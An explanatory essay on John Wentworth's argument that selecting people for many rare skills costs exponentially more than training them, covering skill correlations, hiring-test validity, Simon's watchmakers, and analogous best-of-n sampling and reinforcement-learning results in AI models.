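# Wentworth's argument that selection has a quality ceiling

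## The argument and the unit it counts in

*Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) is a short essay by John Wentworth on how to find people for very hard projects. He published it on 2 June 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post their work. He argues that the effort needed to find one person with many rare skills grows exponentially with the number of skills, and that no search can find anyone better than the best person alive. Training people would avoid both problems, if anyone knew how to do it well. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan (2022) introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction. Abstraction is still the main subject of his yearly research update, *The Plan* (2025).

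Wentworth's essay is about people. He imagines a "delightfully Hard" project, such as genetically engineering a manticore (a mythical beast, part lion and part human), terraforming Mars, or aligning arbitrary machine-learning models. Such a project needs collaborators who are very good at many different things, and there are two ways to get them. Selection means testing people and keeping those who already have the skills, while training means teaching people the skills they lack.

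### Bits of search

If half of all people pass a test, such as one for above-median skill in mathematics, keeping only those who pass halves the set of candidates. Wentworth counts that as one bit of search. In general, a test that a fraction p of people pass supplies log2(1/p) bits. The logarithm is convenient because when two tests are independent, the fractions who pass them multiply, so the bits add.

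About one person in four is above the median in both writing and mathematics, so requiring both takes about two bits of selection. The figure is slightly less than two because people who are good at one tend to be somewhat better than average at the other, though Wentworth thinks such correlations are too weak to spoil the argument. The required level can also be higher than the median. Selecting the top 1 in 32 people at writing takes five bits, because it means halving the population five times. Selecting one person in a million takes about 20 bits, which is roughly what Wentworth would want for the manticore in developmental biology and morphogenesis (the study of how an embryo takes its shape), before considering whether the candidate could communicate or think quantitatively.

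Applying k bits of selection means testing about 2^k people on average. If a fraction p of people pass, call the average number of tests needed to find one of them N. The searcher always runs the first test. With probability 1 − p the candidate fails, and the searcher still needs N more tests on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. With k bits, p is 1/2^k, so N is 2^k. Individual searches can be much shorter or longer than the average. In a search for a one-in-a-million person, half of all searchers would finish within about 690,000 candidates, while one in twenty would still be looking after three million.

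Wentworth links to an older source for the unit, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which proposed a measure of how strongly any process, such as a mind or natural selection, steers towards outcomes high in a preference ranking. Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes, counts those at least as good as the actual one, and divides by the total number. This fraction is the chance of doing at least as well by picking at random, and log2 of its reciprocal is the optimization power in bits. Hiring by test is a very simple case in which the outcomes are people and the ranking is just pass or fail.

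A reader objected under Yudkowsky's post that the measure leaves out the number of trials, and another later separated power (how small a target somebody hit) from effort (what it took to hit it). This distinction is central to Wentworth's argument. Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Shakespeare obviously did not work that way. A result can be extremely improbable as a random draw and still take one person only a few months. Reaching k bits requires 2^k tries only when somebody searches by drawing and testing.

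### The argument in steps

Set out in order, and with one condition that Wentworth attaches to his main claim written as a premise of its own, the argument runs like this:

1. The project needs a single person who clears a high bar in many different skills.
2. Each further skill on the list cuts the fraction of people who clear every bar, so that this fraction shrinks exponentially and the number of people to test grows exponentially.
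3. Training costs add up: teaching someone two independent skills takes the time for one plus the time for the other.
4. Training can in fact give people these skills.
5. Therefore, past some number of skills, training is cheaper than selection, and where no living person clears all the bars it is the only way left.

The number of skills at which training overtakes selection depends less than one might expect on the exact time each takes. Suppose, for illustration, that testing a candidate takes an hour, the bar in each skill is the top 1 in 32, and getting one willing person over that bar takes 2,000 hours of training, about a working year. For one skill, selection takes 32 hours on average and training takes 2,000. For two skills, selection takes 1,024 hours and training 4,000. For three, it is 32,768 hours against 6,000, and for four, more than a million against 8,000. If training took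 ten times as long, selection would also win at three skills, by 32,768 hours to 60,000, but would still lose badly at four, so a tenfold error in the training time moves the crossing point by one skill.

All this assumes premise 4, that training works at some price, which may not be true for some skills.

Premise 1 is also open to question because it requires one person to have all the skills. If the manticore project could divide its work among ten specialists, each one in a million at a different skill, it would need ten separate searches of about a million candidates each, or ten million tests in all. A single person with all ten skills at that level would be one in 10^60. Wentworth says that problems nobody basically understands are likely to require people with many independent skills. This is plausible, since somebody has to notice that a fact from one field solves a difficulty in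 another, but he asserts it more than he argues for it.

### The ceiling and the cost

Wentworth's essay describes two separate limits on selection. The first, the pool ceiling, is that selection cannot return anyone better than the best member of the pool. This would limit even a recruiter who could test every human being instantly and for free, and it holds whether or not skills go together, because choosing among people does not change them. The second, exponential search, is the claim that k bits of search require testing about 2^k candidates. An endless supply of new candidates would remove the pool ceiling but would not reduce the number of tests. A 40-bit person would exist somewhere in the supply, but finding that person would take about a trillion tests. Wentworth says that the search is exponential "even if the number of people is effectively infinite".

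The essay's title refers to the ceiling, but most of its reasoning is about how many applicants selection requires, and nearly any real employer would run out of applicants before reaching the ceiling. Choosing one person from 1,000 applicants provides about 10 bits of selection. That is enough to find someone who is above the median in ten independent skills, which is a fairly modest result from so large a pool. Ten times as many applicants would add only 3.3 bits.

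Wentworth puts the ceiling for humanity as a whole at about 34 bits, based on a world population of about 10 billion. The base-2 logarithm of 10 billion is slightly lower, 33.2, and 34 bits would take 17 billion people. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, which gives 32.9 bits, and projects that it will reach 10 billion only by 2060. The choice of figure makes very little difference, since doubling the population would add a single bit.

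Thirty-three bits are enough to pick out the best person in the world at one skill, but the number available for each skill falls quickly when selecting for several. The table divides 33.2 bits equally among independent skills and gives the highest standard that one person in 10 billion can be expected to meet in all of them.

| Independent skills | Bits for each | Highest bar in each skill |
|---|---|---|
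| 1 | 33.2 | the best in the world |
| 2 | 16.6 | top 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 11.1 | about the top 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 6.6 | top 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 3.3 | top 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1.7 | about the top third |

In the row for ten skills, a person only has to be in the top tenth at each, which is the level of a good student and well short of a leading expert. If the skills were independent, the expected number of people alive who reach that level in all ten would be only about one, with a 37% chance that nobody does.

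The bits need not be divided equally. In Wentworth's example of a manticore engineer, selecting for biology uses 20 bits, which leaves about 10,000 people on a planet of 10 billion. Half of them communicate better than the median person, and perhaps 1 in 32 of those is also strong enough in quantitative thinking. That leaves about 156 people, before excluding those who are retired, still at school, or not interested in the work.

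### Where selection is good enough

Wentworth thinks selection works fine for most employers. Most people, most of the time, work on problems that their field basically understands, where the job is to use known tools in known ways about as well as everyone else does. A large field has plenty of people who can do this, so a few bits of selection are enough to find one. Wentworth says these institutions are not "in the asymptote". His argument applies to anyone who needs a person near or beyond the top of the human range in several respects. He adds that many institutions claim to hire the very best but neither need to nor manage to.

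Wentworth also concedes that one can sometimes make do with a person who has most of the skills. This concession is bigger than his one clause on it might suggest. In the example of ten independent skills with a bar at the top tenth, accepting anyone who clears at least eight raises the fraction who qualify from one in 10 billion to about one in 2.7 million, which lowers the requirement from 33 bits to 21. Thousands of suitable people then exist for a project that can live with two gaps. But Wentworth is also right that the basic picture survives. With a list of twenty skills and a minimum of sixteen, the requirement rises to 41 bits, more than the world's population can supply. Leniency reduces the number of people one must search at every length of list, but that number still grows exponentially as the list gets longer.

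His other reservation is about training. He claims its advantage only "in principle", and he admits in a section heading that we don't know how to train. He thinks schools and companies mostly select, and that the training they do is largely accidental. He still recommends training, on the ground that selection cannot scale to the hardest problems. If training turned out not to work for the skills that matter, the arithmetic of selection would still hold, and the conclusion would be that some projects cannot get the people they need.

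### The same arithmetic in an individual's favour

Two years earlier, Wentworth had used the multiplication of rare fractions to reach an encouraging conclusion. *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019) starts from a version of the economist's joke about the $100 bill on the station floor: if a large gain in money or status were easy to get, someone would have taken it already. One way round this is to be the best in the world at something, but that is hard, so Wentworth suggests being the best at a combination of skills. Becoming a top expert in either proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) or macroeconomic modelling is hard, but it is much easier to reach the point where nobody else is better at both. Economists call the set of such positions the Pareto frontier, and a person on it may be the best-qualified in the world for problems that need both skills.

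Combining specialties gives many more people room to be the best at something. With 100 specialties, only 100 people can be the best at one, but Wentworth counts 10,000 pairs, a million triples and about 10^30 combinations of any size. (The pairs and triples count each order separately; there are 4,950 distinct pairs. The last figure is 2^100, the number of ways to include or leave out each specialty.) He adds two cautions. The first concerns what he calls elbow room. If one rival is slightly better at statistics and another slightly better at gerontology, the person between them is the best choice for only a narrow range of problems. The second is that some combinations have few useful problems to solve. Table tennis and sprinting is one example, whereas cryptography and monetary economics seemed to him in 2019 to have many.

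The advice can be restated in bits. Being in the top quarter at a skill counts as two bits, so it would take 16 or 17 independent skills at that level to single out one person on Earth. Probably few important problems need a middling grasp of 16 subjects. Two independent skills at the 1-in-100,000 level would also single out one person, and a problem worth solving is more likely to need that combination.

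Being one of a kind appeals to an expert in proteomics and macroeconomics because it leaves them without competitors, but it also leaves a project that needs this expert without candidates. The 2019 post is about people who reach the frontier by learning a second field. The years they spend on the two subjects add, while their rarity multiplies. An employer who waits for such a person to apply has to contend with that multiplied rarity.

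## How fast the cost of selection grows

The figures so far have mostly treated skills as independent. Wentworth knows that they are not, but says exponential growth would fail only "if correlation increases rapidly as we add more skills". One reader objected that IQ correlates with practically every skill, but still expected the main point to survive. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the component the tests share the general factor, or g.

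Wentworth replied with a simple model in which g is real and mostly untrainable, and skills are roughly independent among people with the same g. An employer can select for high g first, but must then search within that group for the other skills it needs, and the number of candidates required grows exponentially with the number of skills. If one factor is too crude, Wentworth would add more, but if those factors are independent, the number of candidates also grows exponentially with the number of factors.

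### Ten skills that go together

The model does not support the remark about rapidly increasing correlation. A person's level in skill i can be written as √r·G + √(1−r)·E_i, where G is the person's g, E_i is whatever is specific to that skill, and G and all the E_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The correlation between any two skills is then r, however many skills there are.

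At r = 0.5 the two parts have equal weight, so a person is above the median in skill i when E_i is greater than −G. To be above the median in all k skills, −G has to be lower than all k specific draws. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, −G is another draw from the same distribution. That makes k + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability that −G is the lowest is exactly 1/(k+1). For ten skills this is one person in 11, or 3.5 bits, compared with 10 bits if the skills were independent.

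Other values of r give no such neat formula, but the growth rate is still simple for long lists. The lowest of k normal draws lies about √(2 ln k) below the average. To offset this, G must be about √((1−r)/r) times that amount. The chance that a normal variable exceeds t falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), so the share of people who qualify falls roughly as 1/k^((1−r)/r). The exponent (1−r)/r is 1 at r = 0.5, 2.3 at r = 0.3 and 9 at r = 0.1. However large the exponent, a power of k eventually grows much more slowly than 2^k. The table gives the bits needed to find someone above the median in every skill.

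| Skills | Independent | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 11.2 | 6.7 |

Even a weak constant correlation between skills keeps the number of candidates needed from growing exponentially with the number of skills. At r = 0.1, about 175 people on Earth would be above the median in all of a hundred skills, whereas nobody would be if the skills were independent.

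### Higher bars

Wentworth's reply is much stronger, though, when the bar is well above the median. Suppose we select from people two standard deviations up on g (about one person in 44 is at least that high) and keep r at 0.5. Nearly all of them are above the median in any given skill, so requiring that in one more skill adds only 0.03 bits of selection. Requiring the top 1 in 32 instead adds 1.9 bits. Within this group the skills are independent, so each further skill at that level adds another 1.9 bits, and ten require 19 bits. The number of people to search therefore grows exponentially with the number of skills, as Wentworth says.

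But a searcher can look beyond that group to people with higher g. Among people 3.5 standard deviations above the mean on g, requiring another top-1-in-32 skill takes only 0.3 more bits. Selecting for higher g takes bits once but reduces the bits needed for every skill on the list, so a longer list makes a higher g worth selecting for. Over the whole population, selecting for ten skills at the top-1-in-32 level takes 13 bits when r is 0.5, and the people who qualify average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean on g. Doubling the list to twenty skills adds only 2.4 bits.

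| Correlation between skills | Bits for ten skills at the top 1 in 32 | People alive who would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 31 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.3 | 19 | about 21,000 |
| 0.5 | 13 | about 940,000 |

The correlation also changes the number of skills at which training takes less time than selection. In the earlier illustration, with an hour for each test and 2,000 hours to train one skill, training took less time from three skills onwards. At r = 0.3, selection still takes less time at four skills, about 5,200 hours compared with 8,000, but takes more at five. At r = 0.5, selection takes much less time at ten skills and takes more only at around twenty. The correlation affects this crossing point far more than the exact training time does.

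### Which correlations are realistic

Measured correlations between tests of mental ability are well above zero. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which draws on a large British health study, reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.41 among four cognitive tests, with a general factor (g) accounting for 40% of the variance in scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives the usual range for g's share as 40 to 60%. In the equal-correlation model, that share equals r, so these figures put r at roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

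Hiring measures are closer to what an employer cares about. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected correlations between cognitive ability and other hiring measures. The correlation was 0.30 for structured interviews (the same planned questions for every candidate), 0.38 for work samples, 0.48 for job knowledge and about 0.50, the highest they found, for assessment centres (a series of job-like exercises). Correlations between ability and personality averaged about 0.10.

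A list of mathematics, programming and clear writing therefore probably resembles the columns for 0.3 and 0.5. A list that adds persistence, tact and good judgement of people contains pairs closer to 0.1, so using one r for every pair is an idealisation. Even purely mental tests can correlate as weakly as 0.1. In the battery used in *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, fewer than half of all pairs of tasks reached a correlation of 0.1, though the researchers had included some tasks that they expected to have little to do with general reasoning. *g versus c* notes that low, zero and even negative correlations turn up regularly in published intelligence-test data.

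Wentworth's suggestion of several factors better describes a mixed list of skills. Suppose ten skills depend on one factor and ten on another, with r = 0.5 within each set and no correlation between the sets. Being above the median in all twenty then takes 6.9 bits, compared with 4.4 if all twenty shared a single factor and 20 if they were all independent. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of independent factors, which is usually much smaller than the number of skills. Wentworth's argument about his hardest projects therefore holds only if they draw on many separate factors. Deep knowledge of embryology and of economics may well count as separate factors even for very able people, because years spent on one can't be spent on the other.

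An average correlation may also not apply so far up the scale. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* describes Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that abilities correlate less among people with high g. If it is right, r is lowest among the people a demanding search would find, and the 13 bits above are too few. The evidence is mixed. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports that a meta-analysis found the tendency, but that only a little more than half of its studies directly confirmed the hypothesis and the effect does not seem strong.

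An employer who estimates r from its own staff will get it badly wrong. Suppose writing and mathematical skill correlate at 0.5 in the population, and a firm hires the top 1 in 32 on the average of the two. Among those hired, the correlation is about −0.46, because anyone hired despite weak writing must be outstanding at mathematics. Someone who has spent a career among such colleagues could easily conclude that skills are independent or even trade off. This is Berkson's paradox, which another reader applied to teachability in a comment on Wentworth's essay. Among people who have passed a skills test, the fast learners will seem to have studied the subject less.

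### What the best score is worth

All of this assumes that a test shows how good a candidate is, but real tests do so only in part. The usual measure of how well they do is test validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and the quality the employer wants. Validity matters most when selection is extreme.

If an employer tests a million people and takes the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and score are both normally distributed, the winner's expected quality is the score multiplied by the validity. At a validity of 0.5, this is 2.4 standard deviations, or about the top 1 in 130. The employer has applied 20 bits of selection to the scores and gained about seven bits in quality. The chance that the winner is a one-in-a-million person is roughly 1 in 250.

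The employer must search through far more candidates as the standard rises. To expect someone three standard deviations above average in quality, about 1 in 740 people, the employer needs a candidate who scores six standard deviations above average, which is one in a billion. Correlation between skills makes the search shorter than Wentworth's essay suggests, but error in the tests, which the essay leaves out, makes it longer.

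A validity of 0.5 is also high for most single methods. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared their estimates with those in Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 summary. The last column is calculated from the newer estimates.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Newer estimate | Expected quality of the best scorer in a million (standard deviations) |
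|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.9 |

The estimate for cognitive ability has since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average validity of 0.22. These estimates are averages, and validity varies widely between settings. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues expect it to be below 0.18 in about a tenth of settings.

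The estimates fell mainly because of a change in how a statistical correction was applied. Researchers usually measure validity among people who already have the job. If the employer hired them on the test, their scores cover a narrower range than the applicants' did, which lowers the correlation, so statisticians scale it up to compensate. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested current employees who were hired on some other basis, so the range had hardly narrowed. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had applied the large correction to these studies too.

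Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the new ranking corrects some methods for narrowed range and not others, so a difference between two methods may come only from correcting one and not the other. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections have nothing to do with their principle of not correcting without good evidence. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* raises a different objection, that even a good test looks poor because the studies compare test scores with managers' ratings, which reflect actual performance only in small part.

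The dispute matters a good deal when choosing between an interview and a work sample, but less for Wentworth's argument. Using the 1998 figure for structured interviews would raise the expected quality of the top scorer among a million candidates from 2.0 to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Even a validity of 0.7, far above anything in the table, would raise it only to 3.4, a level that about 1 in 3,000 people reach.

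Combining several methods helps. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across every combination of one to five common measures. The measures near the top of their list tend to be specific to a job, and candidates can improve at many of them through study. This makes them harder to use for a project that nobody yet understands, since it is hard to write a job knowledge test for a job that nobody has done.

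### Judging new researchers

AI safety research is a case of this kind, and there is little evidence about it. Chan (2023) argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that rejected applicants take the verdict too seriously. He writes that first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctoral programme are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. An organiser at a 2015 workshop told Chan that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute, but Chan later worked at several safety organisations.

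The most useful figures in his post come from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and compared that with how promising each seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the first impressions were not biased overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, although most of the ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

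Those two would have failed any strict cut based on the first meeting. But this is one researcher's memory, and the researcher warns that the early ratings are guesses made afterwards. The personal stories in the post are also weak evidence, because people who were correctly rejected seldom write about it. Beth Barnes, who had hired researchers herself, adds that an employer of junior people mostly wants to know how fast they will grow, which is harder to see than what they can do now. Even a perfect skills test would not remove this difficulty.

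### When harder selection picks worse people

With normally distributed errors, a higher score always means higher expected quality, even if the gain is disappointing. This can fail with other kinds of error. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms with either high or low skill, whose performance was skill plus luck. Each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck was normally distributed, the share of high-skill firms kept rising. When each firm drew its luck once, for life, from a distribution with a very long tail, the share rose at first and then sank back to nearly 50%, where it had started, because after enough rounds the survivors were the firms that had drawn enormous luck.

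The long tail in this simulation is about as extreme as statisticians ever use, and few hiring tests can be that bad. The more practical result is that selection worked under both distributions when Denrell and colleagues drew the luck afresh in each period. A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. A famous supervisor or one lucky early paper will impress every committee, so five committees that all read the same CV may add very little.

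Deliberate cheating has the same effect as a long tail. One reader warned Wentworth of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and said it is hard to select from a large number of people without selecting for "lying sociopaths" who game the criteria. The share of cheaters among those selected grows with the number of bits of selection. Suppose one applicant in a thousand can fake a perfect result and the rest are honest. If the employer sets a bar that 1 in 32 honest applicants can clear, fakers are about 3% of those who pass. If 1 in 1,024 honest applicants can clear it, fakers are half, and if only one in a million can, they are 99.9%.

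Wentworth agreed, and called this a huge reason to avoid relying on many bits of selection, separate from the exponential cost. He thinks training suffers from it too, but less, because people running a programme can experiment more and look at the results, and trainees have less incentive to cheat. That seems right unless finishing the programme brings a large reward, such as a certificate that leads to a well-paid job, which would give trainees the same incentive to cheat as people going through selection.

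### Candidates who select themselves

Some readers thought Wentworth had the costs wrong because no employer tests the whole population. One pointed out that people mostly select themselves, so for most work we never have to consider 99.999% of humanity. Excluding that many people supplies 16.6 bits, about half of the bits available from the world's population, without the employer testing anyone. The same reader noted that many people can take tests at once. This shortens a search without reducing the number of tests.

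Self-selection can reduce the employer's share of the testing. About 8,200 people alive are one in a million at some skill. If 82,000 people apply for a job and all 8,200 are among them, the employer has to test ten applicants on average to find one, instead of a million people chosen at random. But self-selection is also a test, and it has errors. Chan is often surprised by how many people don't apply for jobs they are clearly qualified for. If nine in ten of the suitable people don't apply and others apply in their place, the employer needs a hundred tests on average. The best person in the pool also still sets a ceiling on quality, which is lower if the best people don't apply.

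When people respond to a vacancy by learning, they can raise the ceiling, because learning changes the people in the pool. If NASA publishes what it looks for in astronauts, as one reader imagined, ambitious children will study those things, and the combination will become more common than chance would predict. Another reader argued that a sufficiently attractive job will in time create its own candidates. In Wentworth's terms this is training that the candidates pay for, and it works only where the employer can say years in advance which skills the job will need.

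## When step-by-step improvement beats search

Training can take less effort than selection because people keep one skill while they learn the next. This advantage isn't specific to people. Suppose a machine needs ten parts, and one random draw in 32 gives a good enough version of any part, which makes 5 bits per part. A builder who can test each part alone and keep those that pass needs 32 draws per part on average, or 320 in total. If the builder can test only the finished machine and has to redraw all ten parts after every failure, getting the same machine takes 32^10 draws, or about 10^15.

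The first builder needs both a test for each part and a way to keep the parts that pass. Employers usually have the tests, since they can examine an applicant's mathematics and writing separately, but they can't combine one applicant's mathematics with another's writing. Training provides a way to keep the parts, because a trainee who has learned mathematics still knows it when the writing lessons start.

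In intermediate cases, parts affect each other and the builder has to test them in groups. The number of tests then depends mostly on the size of the largest group.

| Parts the builder must test together | Draws needed on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 320 |
| 2 | 5,120 |
| 5 | 67 million |
| 10 | 10^15 |

### Simon's safe

Herbert Simon made the same point in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs to try about half of them, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500 attempts. The clicks help because each one rules out 99% of the remaining combinations, whereas a failed attempt at the whole combination rules out just one.

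Simon warned that the safe example may exaggerate the saving, because it treats every arrangement as equally likely. He also gave a more conservative example, in which two watchmakers make watches of 1,000 parts and have to put down their work whenever the phone rings. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon counts only about half of Hora's work.) Neither watchmaker has to search, so the whole difference comes from keeping finished work.

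Simon applied this to evolution. In 1955 H. Jacobson had estimated how long complex life should take to appear, assuming that the expected time grows exponentially with the amount of information in the result. His estimate made evolution look very unlikely. Wentworth uses the same reasoning when he says that k bits require 2^k candidates. Simon estimated far shorter times because he allowed for stable intermediate forms.

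### Two meanings of "independent"

One reader asked Wentworth whether training scales linearly, so that getting someone from 4 bits to 8 in a skill takes only as long as getting them to 4. Wentworth conceded that his argument is mainly about separate skills, and that progress along a single skill might behave differently. He also pointed out that "independent" has two meanings, which he thought were probably related. It can mean that skills are uncorrelated in the population, which is when selection effort multiplies, or that learning one skill does not change the time needed to learn the other, which is when training times add.

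Two skills can often occur in the same people without one making the other quicker to learn, and the reverse is also possible. Skiing and sailing probably go together in the population because both cost money, but a good skier may take as long as anyone else to learn to sail. Two programming languages used in different industries may have few users in common, although knowing one makes the other much quicker to learn. When learning one skill speeds up learning another, the case for training is stronger, because learning both takes less time than the sum of learning each separately.

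Forgetting is a bigger problem, because the trainee would have to keep practicing to retain earlier gains, and that would put a ceiling on training too. If each skill takes 200 hours of practice a year to maintain, someone with 2,000 working hours a year can maintain at most ten, and maintaining all ten would leave no time to use them.

The concession about a single skill matters less when a project needs many skills. Even if every extra bit in a skill doubled the training time, the total could stay small. The draws needed for each part of the ten-part machine also double with every bit, but each part takes only 2^5 draws, and all ten take 320. But in Wentworth's example of a one-in-a-million developmental biologist, most of the difficulty lies in a single field. If training time doubled with every bit there, training would scale no better than selection.

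### Selecting more than once

The pool ceiling applies when somebody selects once from a fixed pool. But in breeding and natural selection, the survivors' offspring vary, so the next round selects from a new pool.

Suppose a breeder scores 1,000 plants on a normally distributed trait, keeps the better half, and grows 1,000 offspring from them. Assume the offspring match their parents on average and vary as much as the first generation did. Each round then raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations. After ten rounds, the breeder has scored 10,000 plants and the average is 8 standard deviations above where it started, a level that about one in 10^15 first-generation plants would reach. Picking the best of 10,000 first-generation plants would have gained only 3.9 standard deviations.

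Each round applied one bit of selection, but the result is about 50 bits away from where the breeder began. Real breeding is slower, because offspring inherit only part of their parents' advantage and the variation can run out. Repeated selection also has trouble with improvements that need several changes at once. If neither of two changes helps alone, the breeder has to wait for both to appear together, just as the builder has to test two linked parts as a pair.

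Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power ignores the number of attempts, so opening Simon's safe takes about 66 bits with or without the clicks. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found this odd, since climbing a single hill seems easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even when both summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky answered that a problem that is easy for one mind can be very hard for another. So the measure can't be used to predict whether a 50-bit result will take 320 trials or 10^15.

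### Where the bits come from

Wentworth later asked a wider question about research: "where do we get our bits from?" In *MATS Models* (2022), an account of his methods for training alignment researchers, he notes that there are exponentially many possible theories and that only an exponentially small fraction are true or useful. A researcher needs information to single out a true one, and experiments are an obvious source.

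Suppose there are 2^50 possible theories. A researcher who guesses one and tests it will almost always learn only that it is wrong. If each yes-or-no question instead rules out half of the remaining theories, 50 questions are enough to find the right one. Wentworth argues similarly that experiments alone are not enough, because brute-force modelling of a complicated world would take exponentially many of them. Researchers also need theory to know which observations would rule out large groups of possibilities at once.

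He also thinks that testing a single hypothesis is usually a poor use of an experiment, because a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information. He prefers observations that could also reveal something unexpected. In machine learning, for example, he suggests looking at the largest singular values of a matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. They can show whether information passes through a one-dimensional bottleneck, along with much else that the researcher hadn't thought to check.

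One bit of observation can be worth far more than one bit of optimization. Wentworth asked how much more, and dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, answered that there is no limit. If one of two buttons sets a million switches correctly, someone who doesn't know which to press succeeds half the time, and a single bit of information makes success certain. This assumes that someone has already built a machine with such a button.

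### Keeping the best of n outputs

AI developers face a similar choice between searching and training. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs from a model, score them, and keep the highest-scoring one, which leaves the model unchanged. The resulting shift in the distribution of outputs has a simple upper bound. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely the selected outputs have become.

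To derive the bound, rank all the model's possible outputs by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls below a point v only if all n do, which has probability v^n. Its density at v is therefore n·v^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, taken over the selected outputs:

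∫₀¹ n·v^(n−1) · ln(n·v^(n−1)) dv = ln n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·v^(n−1) · ln v dv

The last integral equals −1/n, so the total is ln n − (n−1)/n. For n = 1,024, this is 5.93 in natural units, or about 8.6 bits. The total is less than 10 bits because the best of 1,024 outputs falls outside the model's top 1 in 1,024 about 37% of the time.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Each output takes up an interval on the scale instead of a single point, and lumping points together can only reduce the divergence. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, but it can be far too high when the model has few possible outputs. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs. The pool ceiling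 then keeps best-of-n from moving the model by more than one bit, however large n is, while the formula's value keeps growing.

Beirami and colleagues also analysed a method that draws outputs until one meets a threshold, which is how Wentworth's imaginary employer searches. If the method takes 2^k draws on average, it shifts the output distribution by exactly k bits.

A developer can do much better by selecting one piece of an answer at a time. Beirami and colleagues showed that when the model draws n versions of each block of text and keeps the best before going on, the upper bound grows in proportion to the number of blocks. With ten blocks and 32 versions of each, the model draws 320 blocks and the bound is 36 bits. Selecting among whole answers would take about 190 billion draws to reach the same bound. Selecting by block works only with a scorer that can recognise a promising unfinished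 answer, and good scorers of this kind are hard to make. Beirami and colleagues mention a practical saving of about tenfold.

### Does reinforcement learning teach or select?

Best-of-n sampling takes extra computation for every question, whereas training is done once. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already produce. None of them was responding to Wentworth, and applying his distinction to AI models extends his argument.

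The usual evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

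Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR had mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise the number of problems the model could solve.

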